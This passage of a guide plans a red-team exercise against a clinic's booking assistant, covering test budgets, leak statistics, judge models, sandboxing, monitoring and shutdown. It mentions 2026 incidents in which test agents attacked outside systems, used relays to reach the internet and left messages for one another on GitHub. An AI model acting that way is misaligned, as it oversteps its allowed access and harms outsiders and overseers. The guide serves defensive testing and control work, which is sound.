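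AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, an extra 15 points requires eight times the budget. Even so, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from repeating runs. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

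Extra tokens barely improve results on some tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) raised the token budget on five public benchmarks well beyond the usual limits and averaged the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
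| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the starting token limits were already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on programming tasks by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer case of waste, since models hardly improved with 625 times as many tokens.

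AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking the clinic's assistant can often see whether it has obtained a stranger's appointment details, so longer attempts may be worth paying for. It is harder for an agent to tell whether it has obtained subtly bad medical advice.

Irregular proposes choosing a limit by measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts at one challenge. With a limit of $1 per attempt, it spends $100 and succeeds twice, at $50 per success. With a limit of $5, it spends $400 and succeeds 20 times, at $20 per success. With a limit of $20, it spends $1,500 and succeeds 24 times, at $62.50 per success.

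The $5 limit is the best value for finding many flaws. It is a poor choice for deciding whether a dangerous attack is possible, because a challenge that agents solve only after spending $15 would look impossible. The team should record the success rate at several budgets and, if it is still rising at the highest budget, report the result as a minimum.

### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the clinic's team makes 1,000 attempts and finds no leaks. As with repeated extraction attempts, the chance that n independent attempts are all clean is (1 − p)^n, where p is the leak rate. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

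(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 attempts produce no leak, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 3,000 of every million patient uses would cause a leak. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one leak in a million uses, the team would need 3 million attempts without a leak. At 3 cents per attempt, running the target model alone would cost $90,000.

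*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which reports on 400 automated penetration tests, recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is much better than one run, but even if all 30 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The clinic's limit of 0.3% may also be too low. If the team made its 1,000 attempts by rewording 50 ideas 20 times each, the attempts aren't independent. In the worst case, where all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run only 50 tests and the limit is about 6%. Missed leaks also raise the limit, from 0.3% to 0.375% if the judge misses one in five.

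The most serious problem is that the formula assumes the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the assistant will receive, but attackers choose what they send. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes the assistant leak half the time. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly or publish it, and about half of those attempts will succeed. The team should therefore report that it found no leaks in 1,000 attempts of the kinds it tried, and should not tell patients that the risk of a leak is 0.3%.

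### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A team can learn more from a test that finds no failures by looking at how close each prompt came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, used this measure to predict failures in a large set of prompts from a small sample.

They measured how likely each prompt was to produce the harmful output, using either the model's token probabilities or many sampled replies. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities to show how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Under their method, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest probability expected in a set of that size.

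For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01% chance of causing a leak and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, which means it is multiplied by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives 2.25 and then 1.69, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have about a 0.6% chance of causing a leak, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

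The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

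A tenfold error is large if the clinic wants to know how many patients a flaw will affect. It is more acceptable if the clinic is deciding whether to launch or test for another week, because forecasts of 2% and 0.2% would both justify the delay.

The main tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Checking for any useful instructions took at least 100 replies per prompt. For the clinic, sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 single messages would cost about $640, assuming 3,200 tokens per sample at $2 per million tokens.

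Like the 3/n rule, the forecasts have the weakness of assuming that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of prompts they had sampled, while a popular model may receive billions a day.

### Paying for tests that add nothing

To keep agents from wasting tokens in loops, McFadyen and colleagues had a judge model compare successive answers and ended a run when three in a row meant the same thing. A spending cap per run is also worthwhile. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, set its main limit in dollars and didn't tell the agents about it.

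Duplicate tests waste money and make the team's coverage look broader than it is. The organisers of a 2026 contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), removed repeated attacks by comparing digital fingerprints of the text, which catches exact copies but not rewordings. The clinic's team can group its prompts by meaning before sending them, and group the flagged replies by fault before reviewing them. If 200 of the 500 flagged conversations show the same fault, reading a few instead of all 200 saves nearly 20 hours.

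A cheap judge model can add more to the cost of review than it saves. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 10,000 conversations contain a real leak. A judge that catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations will flag 18 real leaks and 499 harmless conversations. Reviewers will spend almost 50 hours on the false alarms. If a better judge wrongly flags only 1%, the false alarms fall to about 100 and the team saves 40 hours, or $4,000. Even if the better judge costs ten times as much, that adds only $900, so it would still be worth buying.

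Judges can disagree widely. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) used two models to identify hacking sessions in which people had used automated tools. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881. At six minutes each, reviewing the extra 301 sessions would take about 30 hours. Before a large exercise, the team should test its judge on conversations that people have already scored. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework, published in July 2025, for assessing how reliable such judges are.

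A fault in the set-up can waste an entire batch of runs. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a set of results they had already paid for because the agent's example data included real test questions. Problems with the environment, such as crashing browsers and missing files, occurred in about 40% of the failed tasks they analysed on three benchmarks. A trial batch of 50 runs, with someone reading every transcript, would cost very little and would probably reveal a fault that common.

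### Saving money in the wrong place

The easiest way to save money is to stop testing candidates that appear not to work. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recommends successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget and then repeatedly shifts spending to the best ones. On one programming benchmark, this selected a suitable agent for 6.6% of the cost of testing every candidate in full.

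The clinic could use the same approach to choose among types of attack, but it would risk dropping one that rarely works but does serious harm. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing in all of its first 50 attempts. The team should keep a minimum budget for any attack that could expose many records, even if its early attempts fail.

*EarlyEval* uses software to predict whether an agent will succeed and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. That suits developers who compare many versions of a programming agent and can tolerate an occasional wrong prediction. It is riskier in a red team exercise because some of the hardest attacks succeed only late in a long run, as AISI's results show.

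Technical failures can also make a system look more secure than it is. The software in the 400-run study didn't retry requests when Claude's supplier was overloaded, so Claude appeared to complete fewer attacks than it could have. If the clinic's harness counts such errors as failed attacks, an unreliable connection will make the assistant look safer. The team should exclude those attempts from the success rate and run them again.

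Teams under pressure may skip retesting fixes because the report is already complete. But a fix can fail or block only the exact wording in the report. If an attack worked 10% of the time before the fix and the fix did nothing, ten new attempts would still all fail 35% of the time. The team needs 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the attack originally worked 1% of the time. Those 299 attempts cost about $16, or roughly 5 cents each. The team should also try new versions of the attack, which takes more of an expert's time.

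### Dividing the work between people and automation

Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 language-model challenges on Crucible, a hacking training site. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Those who worked by hand were faster when they succeeded, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for those who used automation.

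These figures don't show that automation caused the higher success rate. The users who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or more determined, and only about 5% of the cases involved any automation. The speed comparison is also unreliable, because people are unlikely to write a script for a challenge they can solve in two minutes. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

One recommended approach is for people to devise attacks and let software explore variations. Users who combined manual work with automation succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who relied entirely on automation. The combination may still be better if people used it mainly for harder challenges, but the data can't show whether that's the case.

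Success rates per attempt are an even worse guide. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so a script can have a low success rate and still find more flaws than a person in the same time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that public contests attract many beginners, whose failures lower the human average. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the 2026 contest, 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2% of their chats but 12.8% of the attacks they chose to submit.

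Cost per useful finding is a fairer comparison than cost per attempt. If a tester at the clinic can hold 30 conversations in an hour, each costs $3.33. An automated attempt costs about 55 cents, made up of 5 cents in model usage and an average of 50 cents for reviewing flagged results. That makes it about six times cheaper, though it would seem more than 60 times cheaper if only model usage were counted. A skilled tester is therefore better value if their attempts are more than six times as likely to reveal a new fault.

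*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, 2025) argues that developers should design automation to improve testers' skills and leave them in control, not mainly to save money. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the clinic's costs, where the expensive work is deciding what to test and what a result means. Zhang also notes that automation can spare people hours of reading disturbing material, a benefit that doesn't appear in any budget.

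The clinic could start with two days of manual testing, automate the most promising ideas, and keep some hours to follow up odd results by hand. It would also have to choose a model to write the automated attacks, since a cheap one can make more attempts but an expensive one may make better ones. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two such models on a fixed budget. The forecasts identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

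## How should a team plan an exercise to avoid these failures?

Anthropic and Irregular believed that their test machines were offline, and a METR researcher believed that a login protected a server. Both were wrong, and someone could have tested either belief in a few minutes. A plan should list the assumptions that would hurt people if false, and name a person to test each one before the first run.

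At the clinic, the practice manager owns the assistant and decides whether it launches. A test lead runs the exercise, and an engineer builds the harness and the sandbox. A monitor watches the runs and can stop them. The privacy officer decides what happens to any real personal data that the exercise exposes. One person can hold two of these roles, but the test lead shouldn't also be the monitor, because a test lead with a deadline has a reason to let a doubtful run continue.

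### The official guidance

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. The practices are meant for agents that exist today and work on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", which is now the US government's preferred term, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

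The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of the technical advice on preparation is about limiting what an agent can reach. The agent gets access only to what its task needs. Its network traffic passes through a monitored gateway that allows connections only to addresses on an allowlist. Where possible, it works on machines that the team builds for one run and then destroys, so that it can't leave anything for later agents. The team also tells the agent the limits of its task and builds a way to stop its activity quickly.

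The agencies advise teams to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. One wrong setting therefore shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. They also point out that an agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment, moving physical equipment or contacting an outsider. The clinic's tool for texting patients therefore needs as much care as its network.

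*Securing AI testing environments*, which Australia published on November 12, covers only tests of AI for attacking or defending computer systems, particularly when an agent can run code or the team has switched off safeguards. It recommends threat modelling (working out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection), using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and testing the emergency shutdown.

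The US agencies recommend telling the agent its limits, while the Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support both points.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents attacked outsiders in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing around October 1. With help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor runs as they happen, and revised the design of the tests and their environments. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This standard rules out any plan that is safe only if the agent follows its instructions.

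### Decide what the exercise must answer

The practice manager should write the question the exercise will answer, because they will act on the result. "Can a logged-in patient, using only typed messages, get another patient's data, stop the assistant working for others or run up a large bill?" is a better question than "Is the assistant safe?", which is too broad to plan around.

That question also determines how much access the attackers need. A patient can't run code on the clinic's machines, so the attacking model doesn't need to either. It can write messages for the harness to send. This removes most of the ways an attacking agent could harm an outsider, and the test is just as realistic. A team testing whether an agent could break into a hospital's network has to give it tools, and then needs much stricter precautions.

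The manager should also decide beforehand which results would delay the launch. OWASP AI Exchange suggests setting aside attacks whose success the owner would accept. For example, the clinic probably wouldn't delay the launch if a patient got the assistant to write a poem. The guide also recommends agreeing on minimum coverage at the start, including which parts of the system the team will test, how deeply, and with how many prompts. Without that agreement, a team that runs short of time can quietly drop the hardest part.

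### Write the rules of engagement

The test lead writes the rules of engagement and the practice manager signs them. The rules prevent attacks on the wrong system and delays while people work out who has the authority to stop the exercise.

The rules should identify each target by its address and account, since a name like Riverside Surgery can belong to somebody else. They should permit a short list of systems and forbid everything else, because a list of exclusions, like the one in AISI's July prompt, can't cover every system an agent might find on the internet. The rules should also set the testing hours and permitted methods, and specify what testers must do if they see a real person's data.

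The agent's instructions should match these rules and be true, because falsely telling an agent that it has no internet access makes it easier for the agent to treat a real company as part of the simulation. The effect of the limits seems to fade during a long run, so the team can have the harness repeat them, but the team should still assume that the agent may ignore them.

If an outside evaluator runs the test, the two organisations also need to divide the work, so that neither assumes the other has closed the network. Official guidance doesn't yet settle who should do what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

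A sensible rule is for one side to do each job and the other to check the result. The owner in this table could be the clinic or an AI developer.

| Job | Who does it | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from cloud and model suppliers | Owner | The evaluator reads it before the first run |
| Sandbox and network block | Evaluator | The owner tries to connect to the internet from inside |
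| Keys and spending limits | Owner | The evaluator confirms that the supplier rejects a request over the limit |
| Instructions to the agent | Whoever writes the task | The other side compares them with the signed rules and the real network settings |
| Watching the runs | Evaluator | The owner receives the same alarms and can also stop the test |
| Telling outsiders about harm | Owner | The evaluator may tell them itself if the owner hasn't done so within 24 hours |

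The last row requires a contract clause, because confidentiality terms could otherwise keep an evaluator silent. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The contract should also let the evaluator warn other clients who use the same environment, without naming the client whose test went wrong.

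### Build the environment

The engineer builds the test copy and the sandbox, using the synthetic records, masked logs and separate keys that keep private data out of the exercise. The engineer also needs to list every account and key that software can use. Saul (2026), who runs the team at AWS that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends making this list before an incident, along with a map of where data flows. The clinic's list might have only five entries, such as the harness's API key and the account that reads the test database. An agent could misuse any of them, and the monitor may have to switch them off quickly.

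The gateway should restrict actions as well as addresses, because an agent that can download a program from a website may also be able to post there. The engineer could instead copy the necessary programs to a server inside the sandbox, which is safer because the agent never contacts the original site.

When the harness destroys a single-use machine at the end of a run, it also destroys the evidence of what the agent did there. The machine should therefore send its logs during the run to a place where the agent can't change them. Single-use machines also wouldn't have stopped AISI's agents from leaving messages for one another on GitHub, which is why the US agencies recommend restricting communication between agents as well.

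### Try to break the controls

A network diagram shows how someone intended the network to be set up. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in an interview that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day. If the repair was that quick, the difficult part was noticing the fault, and a diagram of the intended setup wouldn't have helped with that.

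To test the network block, the engineer must first confirm that an outside server the team owns responds to an ordinary computer. The engineer then logs in to the sandbox with the agent's own account and tries to contact that server. The attempt should fail. Without the first step, a crashed server could be mistaken for a working block. The test should also cover any relay the agent is allowed to use, since OpenClaw retrieved AISI's list of models through one.

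The harness should repeat this check at the start of every run and stop if the connection succeeds. If one in 1,000 single-use machines starts with the wrong network setting, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 runs will be affected. A five-second check adds less than three hours of machine time in total across those 2,000 runs.

On the day of the run, the test lead looks up every invented company, web address and email address to check whether any belongs to someone else. This lookup can miss a name, as Irregular's did, so it can only back up the network block. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in .test and .example, so nobody can register them. If those would make the scenario too obviously artificial, the team can buy a realistic address and keep renewing it for as long as anyone uses the scenario.

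Someone who didn't write the task should complete it using only the instructions and systems that the agent will have. This should catch errors like the one that misled some of AISI's agents. If the task tests the limits of a model's ability, it may be too hard for anyone available to complete. The team can then check each stage separately and give the agent a way to end the run and report that it failed. Claude Opus 4.6 had no way to do this when it broke into outside systems.

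The monitor sets off every alarm on purpose, at least once without warning the person on duty, and records how long that person takes to respond. AISI learned in July that a team can't assume an alarm exists for each problem it fears. One successful trial shows that an alarm is connected, but not how often it would miss a real problem. An agent may also do something that nobody thought to simulate.

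To test the shutdown, the monitor stops a small batch mid-run and times how long the last process, model request and charge take to end. If the replies stop but the supplier keeps billing, the shutdown doesn't work.

The US agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before the team relies on them, but that AI be used only where an escape couldn't harm a critical system. However, a team needs a secure sandbox before it can safely let a capable agent attack a sandbox. People can attack the controls first, and an agent can follow on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable and has its outside connections physically removed.

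### Run a small pilot

The test lead then runs a pilot of about 50 attempts, and people read every transcript, so that the team doesn't spend its whole budget on a broken test. At the clinic, model usage for the pilot would cost less than $3, and reading the transcripts would take five hours at six minutes each.

A fault that affects 10% of runs has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts, but one that affects 1% has only a 39% chance, so the full exercise still needs a monitor. The team should compare the pilot's cost with the prediction and search the logs for the canaries in the invented records. It should also test the judge model on a few staged leaks, and should not send it 10,000 conversations if it misses any of them.

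If the pilot leads to a change in the network, prompts or tools, the engineer has to repeat the relevant checks. METR's query tool still had its bug when METR restored it.

### Monitor the runs

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people can't keep up with the volume of data. Johnson reports that the US guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. The failure of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors supports that caution.

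The most useful alarms work without anyone having to interpret what the agent writes. Even in a hacking test, the agent should make no connections to unlisted addresses and create no accounts on outside websites. A single event of either kind is enough to stop a run.

The harness should stop the run automatically, because a human monitor is too slow. If an agent acts every ten seconds and the monitor needs five minutes to see the alert and open the log, the agent will take 30 more actions in that time. The monitor is still needed to judge what happened and to notice unusual behavior that no rule covers.

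Some teams have a person approve each risky action. This can work for a few requests, but someone who has approved 200 harmless ones may not read the next. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing for this approval fatigue. The test lead can slip in a request that the approver should refuse and check whether they refuse it.

### Stop, and decide whether to restart

Anyone on the team should be able to stop the exercise without justifying it first, but restarting should be harder. According to Johnson, the US guidance personally involves senior executives in decisions to pause or restart, after they have heard the risks. At the clinic, the practice manager should approve a restart in writing once the engineer has repeated the checks.

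Saul advises teams to prepare a decision tree for containment, showing which systems they can cut off without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing. The clinic's decision tree would be short. The monitor can immediately disconnect the test copy and cancel the exercise's own API key, because neither action affects patients. The practice manager decides whether to switch off the live booking system, because patients would then have to book by phone.

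The monitor should first cut the network connection but leave the machine switched on, because shutting it down may erase evidence. Next, the team should revoke the keys, since an agent may have copied them somewhere else. The engineer should then save the contents of the machine and look for anything the agent left to restart itself or communicate with later runs.

The team should treat near-misses in the same way on a smaller scale. If the check before a run finds an open connection, the same error may be present in other test environments, and agents may have used the connection in earlier runs, even if no misuse or harm has been found. The US agencies want organisations to have criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents, although they leave a common scoring system for future work.

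### Clean up, report and retest

The engineer removes everything the exercise created, and the practice manager checks the list, which includes test accounts, scheduled jobs, rented servers and files stored with suppliers. A forgotten server at $4 an hour costs $2,880 over 30 days and may hold a copy of the clinic's software that nobody is updating. OWASP AI Exchange warns that deleting a document may not remove it from the search index or temporary storage, so the team should try to retrieve a few deleted records through the assistant. It should also search the live booking system for canaries, because finding one would show that the test copy wasn't separate.

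The test lead writes the report, which includes any accidents and near-misses. OWASP AI Exchange counts gaps in coverage as findings, so the report should list them alongside the flaws. The guide also advises against dismissing a result with serious consequences just because it occurred only once.

The clinic should retest after each fix and whenever it changes the model, the tools or the data that the assistant can reach. A supplier can also replace a model with a newer version when the clinic has changed nothing, so the practice manager should find out how the supplier announces updates and assign someone to read the announcements.

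### Trade-offs

How much realism a team loses through isolation depends on what the exercise is meant to measure. The clinic loses almost nothing, but a developer measuring what a criminal could do with a model may lose a lot. The developer can recover some of that realism by using copies of public websites and programs, then request access to particular live sites if the copies prove inadequate. Whoever makes the request should explain which measurement would be wrong without that access. "Attackers have the internet" is too general a reason, because it would justify open access in every test.

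Monitoring costs money and creates another copy of whatever it records. Suppose a second model watches agents that take 50 turns and add 2,000 tokens on each. If it reads each new step once, it processes 100,000 tokens per run, which costs 20 cents at $2 per million. If it rereads the whole history at every step, it processes 2.55 million tokens, which costs $5.10. Over 10,000 runs, the first approach costs $2,000 and the second costs $51,000. But the cheaper monitor could miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking steps. As a compromise, the monitor can read new steps as they occur and review the whole transcript only when a run accesses something unusual.

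Privacy is a smaller problem when all the patients are invented, although the logs still record what the testers do. Response times and error counts are enough to check whether an exercise is slowing the live booking system, so the monitor doesn't need to read patients' messages.

Disclosure can help attackers as well as victims. If a test agent breaks into a company through a weak password, publishing the details before the company has changed it invites others to do the same. The team should tell the company first, with enough detail for it to search its own records. The team can publish its report after the company has fixed the problem, or on an agreed date if the company does nothing. The US practices have the same three audiences: affected parties, government and the public. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance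 leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some force, because the practices are voluntary and give victims no right to be told anything.

The agencies recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems to the tester. That works only if the victim notices the attack and can tell who was behind it. The companies that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the attacks. The tester therefore has to search its own records for victims.

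Fear of punishment can also discourage disclosure. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) partly addresses this in its *Information security manual (September 2026)*, which explains that nobody can use information volunteered to ASD about a cyber incident for regulatory purposes. Organisations may still have separate legal duties to report. ASD's *Information security manual (December 2026)* includes attempts at unauthorised access among the incidents that organisations should report, so a test agent's failed attack on a third party would count.

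Near-misses are easier to disclose because they have no victim. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Near-misses seem better suited to the exchange. For example, a short note that a certain type of sandbox started with network access enabled would let other teams check theirs the same day.

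### How well supported is this advice?

The 2026 incidents are the reason for network checks before each run, truthful instructions, live monitoring and limits on communication between agents. They show what went wrong without these measures, which is weaker evidence than direct evidence that the measures work.

Least access, allowlists, short-lived keys, written permission and shutdown drills are ordinary computer security measures that organisations have long used against human attackers and faulty software. The US agencies link many of their recommendations to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. A blocked connection stops an agent as it would a person, but an agent may search for a gap for longer than most people would, so a small error in the settings matters more.

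Other parts are largely untested. The advice to repeat the rules during a run extrapolates from one experiment, and the advice to give agents a way to abandon a task rests mainly on one accident. Nobody has established which severity scores or near-miss criteria work best. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and sets out AISI's aim to develop better, voluntary ones with the industry. The time limits and spending thresholds in the clinic's plan are also judgements, which the team should adjust after the pilot.

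### The clinic's plan

The clinic's test environment will exist for two weeks. If the checks and the pilot take two of the ten working days, eight seven-hour days remain for the 10,000 conversations. Each conversation has five turns, so the harness needs to send about 15 messages a minute. That rate is low enough to run everything during working hours, so nobody needs to leave the harness on overnight. The monitor can spend most of that time reviewing the 50 hours of flagged conversations, as long as the alarms are loud.

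| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a logged-in patient, by typing messages, get another patient's data, block other users or run up a large bill? |
| Launch rule | Any confirmed leak of another patient's data delays the launch, as does any single message that costs more than 5 cents |
| Target | A copy of the whole assistant with the settings planned for launch |
| Forbidden | The live booking system, real patients and staff, the suppliers' own systems, and anything else the signed rules don't list |
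| Records | Invented patients only, in realistic numbers, with reserved phone numbers and a canary in each record |
| Attackers | Two testers, and a model that writes messages but has no tools |
| Account | A separate supplier account, with a key that works only for the test's models and expires on the last day |
| Spending on models | $535 expected; the harness stops at $640 and the supplier cuts off the key at $800; the retest has its own key with a $200 limit |
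| Checks before each batch | The sandbox can't reach the team's outside server; the texting tool is a stub; a staged alarm reaches the monitor within one minute |
| Stop immediately | One real patient's details appear; one connection goes to an unlisted address; one text or email leaves the copy; the live booking system slows for no known reason |
| Stop on a threshold | More than 2% of ordinary requests fail over five minutes, or a batch costs twice its prediction |
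| Evidence | Masked logs, at most three examples of each fault, and deletion of unmasked evidence within 14 days of a confirmed fix |
| Contacts | Phone numbers and deputies for the practice manager, test lead, engineer, monitor and privacy officer, plus the security desks of the model supplier and cloud provider |
| Restart | The practice manager approves it in writing after the engineer repeats the checks |

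This plan leaves out some of what the US agencies recommend, such as independent auditors and attacks on the sandbox by AI agents. These measures would cost a small clinic more than they are worth as long as the attacking model can only write messages. If the testers later want to give that model a web browser or let it run code, they should stop and write a new plan, because the signed rules would no longer describe the risk the practice manager accepted.
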